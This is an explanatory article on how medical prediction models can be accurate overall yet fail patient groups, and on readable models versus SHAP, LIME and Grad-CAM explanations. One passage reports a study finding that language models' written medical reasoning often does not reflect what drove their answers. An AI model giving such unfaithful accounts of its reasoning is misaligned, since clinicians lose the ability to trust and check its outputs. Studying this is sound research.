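# How explanations help clinicians detect when a medical AI should not be used on a given patient group

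## How a medical AI can be accurate overall and wrong for one patient group

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that estimates the probability that a patient has or will develop a disease. Hospitals use such models to read X-rays, warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and help choose between treatments. A model can be accurate overall but fail one patient group. The patients in a group share a trait that may change how well the model works, such as age, a second illness, skin tone or the hospital that treats them. Some researchers hope that explanations of a model's output will let clinicians catch such failures. Others doubt it, and part of the dispute comes from how people measure accuracy.

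### What a model puts out, and how to score it

A medical AI takes data from the patient's record, such as age, vital signs, blood tests or a scan, and usually outputs a number. The Epic Sepsis Model, which runs in hundreds of American hospitals, gives every emergency and ward patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital picks a threshold, and staff receive an alert when a patient's score exceeds it.

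*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard performance measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data from 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At the usual threshold, a woman with an estimated risk of 10% or more would have the more extensive operation. Using this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that a woman with cancer needs.

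- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model leaves unflagged, here 296 of 460, or 64%. A higher threshold raises specificity and lowers sensitivity.
- AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; ADNEX reached 0.91.
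- Calibration is the match between predicted and observed risk: among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the disease. ADNEX fell short here, with 23% more cancers than it had predicted.

A model can have a good AUC and bad calibration, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If someone divided every ADNEX risk by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold.

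These figures describe only the patients they were measured on, so researchers call for external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from a place or time it did not learn from. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of the current Epic model at four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, although every site had first tuned the model to its own records. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. A difference between the patients a model learned from and those it is now used on is usually called distribution shift.

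A model's measured performance also depends on the unit being scored. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same Epic model had an AUC of 0.86 per hospital stay and 0.62 per individual prediction.

### How an average hides a group

Suppose a model reads scans from 10,000 patients. For 9,500 of them, it is right 92% of the time, or 8,740 times. The other 500 share some trait, and for them it is right only 60% of the time, or 300 times. Its overall accuracy is 90.4%, or 9,040 correct readings out of 10,000.

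The model is wrong for two in five of the 500 patients in the small group, but this lowers its overall accuracy by only 1.6 points, from the 92% it would have reached had it done equally well for everyone to 90.4%. Few readers would notice the difference. These patients make up 5% of the total and account for about a fifth of the errors.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found the same pattern in real X-rays. A model for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of fractures. A radiologist on the team then sorted the fractures by type by hand, because the original labels recorded only whether the hip was broken. The model caught only 91.1% of femoral neck fractures labelled "cervical", which were fairly uncommon, and 90.0% of subtle fractures, which made up just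 38 of the 643 fractures. Missing labels are a common obstacle. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the patient details that developers have on file.

A model that performs as well as experts overall can also be less accurate for some patient groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a chest X-ray model that matched or beat board-certified radiologists on several findings. The model wrongly labelled women, younger adults and Black patients healthy more often than other patients, and Black women even more often. Radiologists reading the same images showed smaller gaps between groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that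 earlier models underdiagnosed under-served groups.

Unequal error rates can come from two different faults. A model may separate sick patients from healthy ones poorly within a group, which lowers the group's AUC. Or it may rank them correctly but score the whole group too high or too low, so that a threshold shared with other groups falls in the wrong place. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared race groups in 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals and found no significant difference in AUC in any of them. But false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6.

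If a model's scores are consistently too high or too low for one patient group, a hospital can correct for this by changing the threshold for that group, without retraining the model. Yang and colleagues applied one threshold to all patients, so this change might close part of the gap they found. Poor ranking of patients within the group is a worse problem, because no threshold can fix it.

### Three causes of group failure

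The simplest cause is that the group is rare or absent in the training population, the patients whose records the model learned from. Hua, Heller and colleagues, in *Are children present in the public medical imaging datasets supporting AI development?*, found that children make up less than 2% of patients in public imaging datasets and that a third of the datasets give no ages. The team also trained models to detect an enlarged heart on adult X-rays, then tested them on healthy children. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?*, from Cincinnati Children's, reports that the models wrongly flagged the youngest children most often, especially those under two. A toddler is an out-of-distribution patient for such a model, meaning one unlike the patients in its training population, so the model's past accuracy is no guide to its accuracy for that toddler.

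A model can also fail a well-represented group if it relies on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a medical sign of the disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The model therefore did worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

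The remaining cause is that a patient's recorded outcome depends on the treatment that patient received. In confounding by treatment, a group does well because doctors treated its patients more aggressively, and the model rates the group as low risk, as one pneumonia model did with asthmatics. Undertreatment can also make a group look higher risk than it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Stem-cell transplant patients fall below that threshold, so they do not receive ECMO and more of them die. Later records then seem to confirm that they could not have been saved.

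Monitoring a model after release may not reveal that it is harming a group of patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can cause such harm while still separating high-risk from low-risk patients well. *From algorithms to action* concludes that a hospital cannot predict from a model's accuracy under past treatment habits what will happen when clinicians use the model to change those habits.

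### Withholding the system, or overruling it

A developer, regulator or hospital that suspects a medical AI fails for one patient group can withhold it from the whole group before anyone uses it. A clinician with the same suspicion can overrule the system for the patient they are treating. People often confuse these two decisions.

*The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) defends sometimes withholding a system from particular patient groups, rather than delaying it for everyone or releasing it to everyone. Its clearest example is a breast cancer tool from the University of Cambridge, which was built on the records of almost a million women and is not available to men, who have about one case of breast cancer for every hundred in women. A harder case is Google's skin app, DermAssist. The model behind it was trained on 16,530 images, of which 46 showed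 the darkest skin type.

Whether to use a medical AI on a group for which it is less accurate also depends on what care the group would get instead. Vandersluis and Savulescu allow that an app with many false alarms might still help dark-skinned patients if it sent more of them to a specialist in time. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* partly supports this view, reporting that established systems no longer outperformed human practitioners in disadvantaged groups but were not significantly worse. Withdrawing the system would do little for these patients, unless the local standard of care was too low to be a useful benchmark.

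Clinicians decide whether to overrule a model at the bedside, often within minutes, for one patient who belongs to many groups at once. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalization* that the patients on whom a model is untrustworthy may not fall into the familiar categories of sex, age or ethnicity, and that models can "fail silently" on them. Clinicians then risk overreliance, which means following the system's advice when it is wrong.

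Software can also flag patients for whom a model may be unreliable. *Toward Clinically Useful AI* describes such a check on GRACE, a score for the risk of death after a heart attack. Its developers built a second risk model from the same data and looked for patients on whom the two models disagreed. For the 1% of patients with the most disagreement, GRACE did little better than random guessing, and the developers advise against using it for them. Goetz and colleagues caution that a warning method may fail on unfamiliar patients just as the model does, and they want a human involved wherever the result affects a patient directly.

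Error counts over hundreds of patients can support a decision not to use an AI on a patient group. They help a doctor much less in judging a single prediction, which is where many people expect explanations to be useful.

### Kinds of explanation

*Translating AI to Clinical Practice* (2023) argues for explanations on the grounds that ordinary testing can miss a model's faults. Developers often test a model on data with the same bias as the training data. If most patients with a collapsed lung in both datasets have a chest drain, a model that relies on the drain rather than the collapse itself will pass. Testing on external data would expose this fault, but that data may not exist. An explanation might show the drain's influence without it.

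Explanations come in several forms. An interpretable model is simple enough to read directly, such as a set of rules or a sum of curves, and a model-based explanation comes straight from that structure. For models too complex to read, a separate method can produce a post hoc explanation after the prediction. A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for one prediction. For a sepsis score, it might assign one share to heart rate and another to age. A saliency map does this for an image by overlaying a heatmap. A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences and usually comes from a language model.

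Any of these explanations can look right but misrepresent how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. In medicine, a plausible explanation is one that looks sensible to a clinician. If the collapsed-lung model was using the drain, a heatmap highlighting the edge of the lung would be plausible but unfaithful. A heatmap highlighting the drain would be faithful, and because it looks medically odd, it could alert a doctor. An explanation method that always produces sensible pictures would therefore be useless for detecting this kind of error.

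Written rationales clearly carry this risk, because language models write fluent medical prose however they reached the answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial language models from 2025 100 medical exam questions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They then blanked out the material for one reasoning step at a time and asked again. Blanking out this material changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. That is low for text presented as the model's reasons, although an unchanged answer does not prove that the model did not use a step, because exam questions often contain more clues than are needed to answer them.

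### Four views and four questions

There are four main views on who should read explanations and when. Some people think hospitals should use only models whose workings clinicians can understand. Others accept complex models, provided that the clinician who receives a prediction also gets an explanation of it. Sceptics would rely on testing in each patient group instead of explanations, while others would give explanations to auditors, who look for faults before release. The choice between these views depends partly on whether explanations show what the model uses, reveal patients unlike those it learned from, and separate causes from correlations, and on whether clinicians notice the warning and act on it.

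## The first view: use only models that clinicians can read

Computer scientists Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argue for medical models that an expert can read in full. The expert can then find and remove dangerous patterns before any hospital uses the model on patients. In the best-known example, a pneumonia project, a fault was visible in a readable model that a more accurate but unreadable model had almost certainly learned too.

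### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of arithmetic too complicated to follow. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

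The project also tried a method that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The researchers wanted a model to help decide whom to admit, so a hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

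The neural networks had learned from the same patients, so the researchers assumed the networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma input, but decided not to use the networks on patients because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and therefore look low risk.

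Ordinary testing would not have revealed the danger to asthmatics. Those in the test records had also received intensive care and survived, so a model that rated them as low risk would have scored well on them. This is the strongest argument for readable models, because a pattern that would harm patients can improve a model's score on an accuracy test.

The researchers went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

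### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was as easy to correct as logistic regression but more accurate. They used a generalized additive model, which gives each input its own curve, reads a score off each curve for the patient, and adds up the scores. Their version also has terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death. The function g converts this probability, p, into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds can take any value, so the model can add scores without predicting a risk below 0% or above 100%. The baseline b₀ sets the average risk, fⱼ is the curve for a single input such as age, and fᵢⱼ gives a score for each combination of values of two inputs.

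Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, but real risks often don't follow straight lines. In the pneumonia model, the age curve is flat until about 50, climbs steeply from the mid-60s and levels off in the late 80s. The pair terms capture how two variables act together, which two separate curves cannot. For example, among patients with cancer, the youngest had the highest risk, while among patients without cancer the risk rose with age.

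The 2015 study used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the original project, with 46 features each. The software first fitted a curve for each feature, then searched the remaining errors for useful pairs of features, keeping 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. On the 4,352 patients reserved for testing, the model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The comparison did not include a neural network, but in the 1990s one had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset. The readable model beat logistic regression by 0.014, so it came close to the network's accuracy but may not have equalled it.

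The model had learned that asthma lowers risk, and this time a separate graph showed the pattern. Two more graphs looked suspicious because they showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the predicted risk of death. The 1990s project had noticed neither pattern. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. They recommend further investigation before anyone changes those terms in the model, because a graph cannot show why a risk is low.

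### Editing a curve

Each term contributes separately to the total, so an expert can change one without changing the others. Suppose the baseline log-odds are −2.2, about the average risk in the pneumonia data, and a patient in their late 80s with asthma gets +0.35 for age, −0.40 for asthma (a figure invented for this example) and zero for all other terms. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−total)).

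| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40, as learned | −2.25 | 9.5% |
| 0, removed | −1.85 | 13.6% |
| +0.40, reversed | −1.45 | 19.0% |

If a hospital admitted everyone with a risk above 10%, removing the asthma term would lead it to admit this patient instead of sending them home. Few asthmatics went without intensive treatment, so the data cannot show whether 13.6% or 19.0% is closer to the truth, and the editor has to choose on medical grounds.

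The current form of this method is the explainable boosting machine, which builds each curve from many small decision trees. It goes through the inputs repeatedly, correcting a little of the remaining error each time. Researchers have applied it to several medical problems. *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI* uses one for the perinatal mental health care of Aboriginal women, partly because some clinicians hesitate to rely on models they cannot read.

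*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors edit the curves on screen. In one session, a physician worked on a model trained on 26,564 children to predict which of them would receive treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C), although a higher fever should not make a child safer. The physician flattened the dip, suspecting that doctors had delayed treating these children to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician kept a plateau in the curve for breathing rate because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe somewhat fast without having sepsis, and a smoother curve would have hidden this.

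The team also edited the 2015 pneumonia model. They set the asthma term to zero and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, whose predicted risk had been about the same as that of people 30 years younger. The second edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients in the displayed sample, and the model wrongly flagged two more of them as likely to die. The program showed that these patients were disproportionately women, so the editors could see which group would get more of the extra false alarms.

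These edits depend on the editor's judgement. The sepsis physician preferred false alarms to missed cases, but Wang and colleagues point out that the opposite preference might suit a model for prostate cancer screening. One of the seven data scientists who tried the program worried that anyone "can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues expected a large hospital to adopt a version of the edited sepsis model, but they report no results from patients.

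### What happened when doctors read a whole model

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an explainable boosting machine from the University Hospital Münster in Germany, trained on 15,589 stays in intensive care. The model predicted which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed all 85 of its terms in four hours, or about three minutes per term.

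They found problems in 33 terms and removed 18. Their most useful discovery was that the hospital had changed how it measured blood clotting in 2019, so five terms based on older test results no longer applied to new patients. A developer looking only at accuracy on the older records would have missed this. Removing the 18 terms did not make the model less accurate. Its AUC on the most recent data was 0.680, compared with 0.646 before the inspection and 0.665 for a complex model built from many decision trees.

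Reading the model was harder than the pneumonia example suggests. The team could not work out what 17 of the terms meant, including all five pair terms, which influenced predictions most. Doctors normally consider many measurements together over a patient's whole stay, and they found it difficult to judge one in isolation. They also tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and they trusted the software more when a curve was hard to understand. Hegselmann and colleagues expect another team would have removed different terms.

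The inspection also covered only the inputs the model used. The software had picked 80 of 1,423 features, and the patient's sex was not among them. If the model had worked less well for women, none of its curves would have shown it. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that automatic selection may have dropped confounders and so made them impossible to spot.

Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that explainable boosting machines and similar models produce curves and maps too jagged for people to check against what they know. Koike's alternative limits each term to a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. With 15 such terms, it had an AUC of 0.824 on a diabetes dataset, compared with 0.831 for an explainable boosting machine and 0.825 for plain logistic regression, so the more flexible curves added very little on these data. Koike did not test whether clinicians find more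 faults in the simpler maps.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

If readable models were much less accurate, hospitals would have to weigh the faults that experts could find in them against the extra errors the models made. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that this trade-off is unavoidable. When the data are structured, as in a table of meaningful inputs such as age and blood pressure, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. Rudin adds that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss part of the benefit, because people who can read a model also find and correct errors in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the models and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. The clotting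 test in Münster is a medical example of reading a model to find and correct problems in the data.

Rudin also rejects keeping a complex model and adding a separate explanation. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, the hospital could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong for one patient in ten, and the clinician does not know which one. An unreadable model also makes it hard for doctors to account for facts that are not in the data, because they cannot tell whether the score already reflects what they know about a patient.

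Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an unreadable model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an unreadable model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Rudin expects resistance from companies that charge for each prediction, because a model simple enough to publish is hard to sell.

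Both proposals depend on how often readable models keep up. Recent work suggests that on tables they usually come close, although much of it does not test readable models on patient records:

- Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, compared methods on eight prediction tasks using hospital records. Models that simply counted each patient's diagnoses and drugs had the best AUC on five tasks, and a system built on language models had the best on three. The inputs were simple, but the models that processed them were not readable.
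- *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared two complex methods on two intensive care databases. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.819 and 0.792. TabPFN-3, a much newer neural network for tables, scored 0.792 and 0.759. Newer methods are therefore not always better on patient data, but this comparison does not show how a readable model would have done.
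- Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, ranked methods on small general-purpose datasets. An earlier TabPFN had the best average rank, 1.63, followed by an explainable boosting machine at 2.26 and XGBoost at 3.30. Caruana is one of the authors, and ranks do not show how large the differences were.
- *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a cost. A complex model had an AUC of 0.917, and an additive model with smooth curves had 0.900.

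With a gap of 0.017, the complex model would rank about two more pairs of people correctly in every hundred. The gap might have been smaller with an explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves from trees, because Caruana and colleagues found in 2015 that such curves were more accurate than smooth ones. Still, *Explainability in action* notes that combinations of trees are among the models that most often perform best when healthcare researchers compare them. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models should be less accurate than complex ones when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. Curves for single inputs and terms for pairs of inputs cannot represent such effects.

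Hegselmann and colleagues compared the two kinds of model more directly. When they retrained both of their models on records from an American hospital, the complex model did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.772 against 0.760 for the readable one. In Münster, the readable model had done slightly better. For tabular hospital data like this, accuracy is a weak reason to reject a readable model.

### Too many terms to read

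Model size is a bigger problem. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features from 195,901 patients. It performed about as well as the best complex model, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784, but it had 4,456 terms. Reading them all at the Münster team's pace would take more than 200 hours.

Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance and, for an individual patient, showing those that affect the prediction most. They expect fewer than 100 terms to matter for most patients. This may help a doctor understand one prediction, but it gives up the main advantage of the first view, which is that clinicians can check the model before the hospital uses it. Sorting the whole model by average importance can also rank a term low when it matters only to a small patient group. Pregnancy, for example, might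 have a large effect on predictions for the few pneumonia patients who are pregnant but almost no average effect across all patients. Another option the paper lists is to sort terms by the largest effect they can have on any patient, which would move pregnancy nearer the top.

Rudin prefers much smaller models, arguing that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. By that standard, even the pneumonia model's 56 terms are too many to consider together. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) likewise argues that intensive care scores should use few enough variables to be easy to calculate. One such score, in *Risk Factors and Prediction Models for Early and Long-Term Mortality*, estimates the risk of dying within 90 days of receiving a mechanical heart pump. It adds up points for seven predictors, including age and the type of pump,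 and gives risks from 3.6% to 75%. A doctor can check every part of such a score, but most patient traits have no term in it, so there are few places where the doctor could see a problem with one group.

### Patterns that survive an edit

Removing one term may leave the pattern behind it in other terms. The pneumonia data include chronic lung disease and wheezing as well as asthma, and many patients have more than one of these. Suppose the patient in the earlier example also has chronic lung disease, which contributes −0.20 (another invented figure). Removing only the asthma term gives a predicted risk of 11.4%, while removing both terms gives 13.6%. An editor who removed only the asthma term would leave the predicted risk too low, possibly for the same reason that the asthma term lowered it.

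Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model could make this worse. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features changes the curves of correlated features. The new model might transfer part of the asthma effect to wheezing, and clinicians would no longer have an asthma graph where they could notice the problem. It is safer to train the model with the suspicious input and edit its term afterwards. GAM Changer helps by listing the features that are unusually common or rare among the patients an edit affects, but the editor still has to decide which of them carry the same pattern.

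### Images have no named features

Curves are useful when each input has a meaning of its own. A model receives an X-ray as a grid of pixel brightnesses, and the same pixel may fall on a rib in one patient and on lung tissue in the next, so a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for that pixel. The pneumonia dataset did include X-ray findings, such as fluid around the lung, but only as named features already read from the image.

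Rudin accepts that deep neural networks perform far better on images and that readability is harder to define for image models. But she argues that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. One option for complex data is case-based reasoning, in which a model bases its prediction on similar earlier cases. If the collapsed-lung model worked this way, a radiologist might see that it had matched one chest drain with another, but would still have to work out which shared detail had affected the prediction.

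Rudin concedes that explaining an unreadable model can help here. One neural network for X-rays was using the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and nothing about the patient's health. According to Rudin, its developers could not have missed this with an interpretable model, or even with an explanation of an unreadable one.

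## The second view: explain each prediction to the clinician who receives it

Many of the AI tools radiologists now use are too complex for anyone to understand. Supporters of the second view would keep these tools as long as clinicians are given the reasons for each prediction they receive. Clinicians can then compare those reasons with their own and overrule the prediction if its reasons are wrong.

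### Why check predictions one at a time

Clinicians often know something about a patient that isn't in the record. Suppose a sepsis model gives a high score to a patient whose heart is racing, and the nurse knows the patient has just inhaled an asthma drug that speeds up the heart. The score alone does not show how much of it comes from the heart rate. If an explanation attributes most of the score to heart rate, the nurse has a good reason to discount the alert. If it attributes most of the score to fever and low blood pressure, the nurse should take the alert seriously despite the drug.

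A clinician who disagrees with a model's output but cannot see why the model produced it has no rational way to settle the disagreement. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) calls this the reconciliation problem, a term taken from earlier work.

A check on each prediction also works for patient groups that nobody thought to test. To measure accuracy in a group, someone has to suspect a problem, identify the patients in the group and collect data on enough of them. In the pneumonia project, even measuring accuracy among asthmatics would not have exposed the danger to them. But a doctor who saw asthma lowering a patient's predicted risk could have objected on medical grounds alone.

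The check also continues after release, when a hospital may change a blood test or start admitting different patients. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that makes correct predictions for the wrong reasons may fail badly on patients who differ even slightly from those it was trained on. They want clinicians to compare the model's behaviour with medical knowledge before acting on its output.

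### The check at the bedside

In practice, the check might go as follows:

1. The doctor examines the patient and forms a judgement before looking at the prediction.
2. The doctor reads the prediction and the inputs that contributed most to it.
3. The doctor looks for an input that has no medical relevance, an important finding that is missing, or a finding that pushes the risk in the wrong direction.
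4. The doctor follows the prediction, gives it less weight or ignores it, and reports any fault to the people who maintain the model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a 68-year-old woman with asthma has pneumonia and is breathing fast, and her doctor wants to admit her. The model predicts a 5% risk of death, and the hospital normally sends patients home if their risk is below 10%. The explanation starts from an average risk of 11%, adds 2 percentage points for age and 3 for fast breathing, and subtracts 3 for normal blood pressure and 8 for asthma. The doctor knows that asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia, so the largest contribution has the wrong sign, which is a good reason to admit her despite the low score.

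An irrelevant input, such as the word "portable" on an X-ray, can be just as easy to spot. A missing finding is harder to interpret. If the woman also takes steroids, which weaken the immune system, and the explanation does not show them, the model may have no data on them. Or it may have used them but given them too little weight to appear on a display that shows only the top few contributions.

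Some predictions have no dominant input to check. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* describes a model for planning brain tumour operations. In the predictions that were least confident and incorrect, no single feature had much influence, so a surgeon looking for one bad reason would have found none.

The check also takes time, and an emergency doctor may have only seconds. Heart surgeons, by contrast, can discuss a risk estimate in a team meeting before an operation. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* says that explanations support such discussions and let doctors detect implausible model behaviour.

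### SHAP: sharing out the credit

The most common way to calculate contributions for data in a table is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and are a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP divides the change in predicted risk among the inputs in the same way.

Suppose a model uses two inputs, age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. With neither input known, the predicted risk is 10%. It is 20% with lactate alone, 14% with age alone and 30% with both. How much credit an input gets depends on which one comes first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

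| Order | Points added by lactate | Points added by age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 20 − 10 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Age, then lactate | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 13 | 7 |

The two shares add up to 20 points, the difference between the starting risk of 10% and the prediction of 30%. Lactate alone adds 10 points and age alone adds 4. Together they add another 6, which SHAP splits equally between them.

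For any number of inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include i, and v(S) is the predicted risk when the model has only the inputs in S. The second bracket is how much the predicted risk changes when the model is also given input i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The sum runs over every possible S. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets of inputs, so the software usually estimates the answer or uses a faster method designed for that type of model.

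Most models cannot run with an input missing, so to imitate an unknown lactate level, the software typically fills in values from a set of reference patients and averages the resulting predictions. The choice of reference patients can change the explanation without changing the prediction. If the reference patients were all the same age as this patient, the starting risk would be 14%, lactate would get all 16 points of the increase and age would get none. A doctor worried about how the model treats very old patients would then see no sign that age mattered.

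A doctor also cannot correct a prediction by subtracting one input's share. Suppose the laboratory reports that the lactate sample was spoiled. Subtracting lactate's 13 points from 30% gives 17%, but the model's prediction without lactate is 14%. The doctor can see that the prediction relies on a bad value, but needs to run the model again without that value to get the corrected prediction.

### LIME: imitating the model near one patient

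LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases similar to this patient. It has four steps:

1. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's data. For an X-ray, it divides the image into patches and hides different patches in each copy.
2. It runs the complex model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
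4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the predictions. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

The software chooses the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

In this formula, f is the complex model, z is an altered copy, π(z) is the weight given to z based on its similarity to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple.

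Suppose the four risks in the lactate example are the predictions for four altered copies. If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 8.5 and adds 13 for lactate and 7 for age. It predicts 28.5% for the patient instead of 30%, because a plain sum cannot represent the extra risk when both inputs are present. If the copy with both inputs instead counts four times as much as the copy with neither, and the other two each count twice as much as the copy with neither, the best-fitting sum adds 14 for lactate and 8 for age. Durak and colleagues likewise caution that LIME's results can depend on its settings, which a clinician reading the explanation may never see.

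### Grad-CAM: a heatmap from inside the network

SHAP and LIME can work with any model, because they only need to change its inputs and record its outputs. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the internal calculations of an image network to draw a saliency map.

The network passes an X-ray through many layers. The last of the layers that Grad-CAM uses produces a set of feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers. A high number means that a certain visual pattern, such as a thin tube, is present in that part of the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a disease would change if the numbers in each map rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, and its average over the grid gives the map a weight:

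αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for the disease, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of map k, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces any negative totals with zero:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Finally, the software enlarges the grid and lays it over the X-ray as a heatmap.

Suppose a model that detects collapsed lungs has one map for tubes, weighted 0.6, and one for the edge of the lung, weighted 0.1. The tube map is 5 at the chest drain, the edge map is 4 at the lung's edge, and both are zero elsewhere. Multiplying each value by its weight gives a heat of 3.0 at the drain and 0.4 at the lung's edge. The drain is therefore much brighter on the heatmap, and a radiologist can see that the model is relying on it.

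Grad-CAM removes negative totals, so a radiologist cannot see which areas lowered the score. This rules out one part of the bedside check, looking for findings that push the risk in the wrong direction. The grid is also coarse. If an X-ray is 224 pixels wide and the grid has seven columns, each cell is 32 pixels wide. A drain and the lung's edge may fall in the same cell, and the heatmap cannot show which of them mattered.

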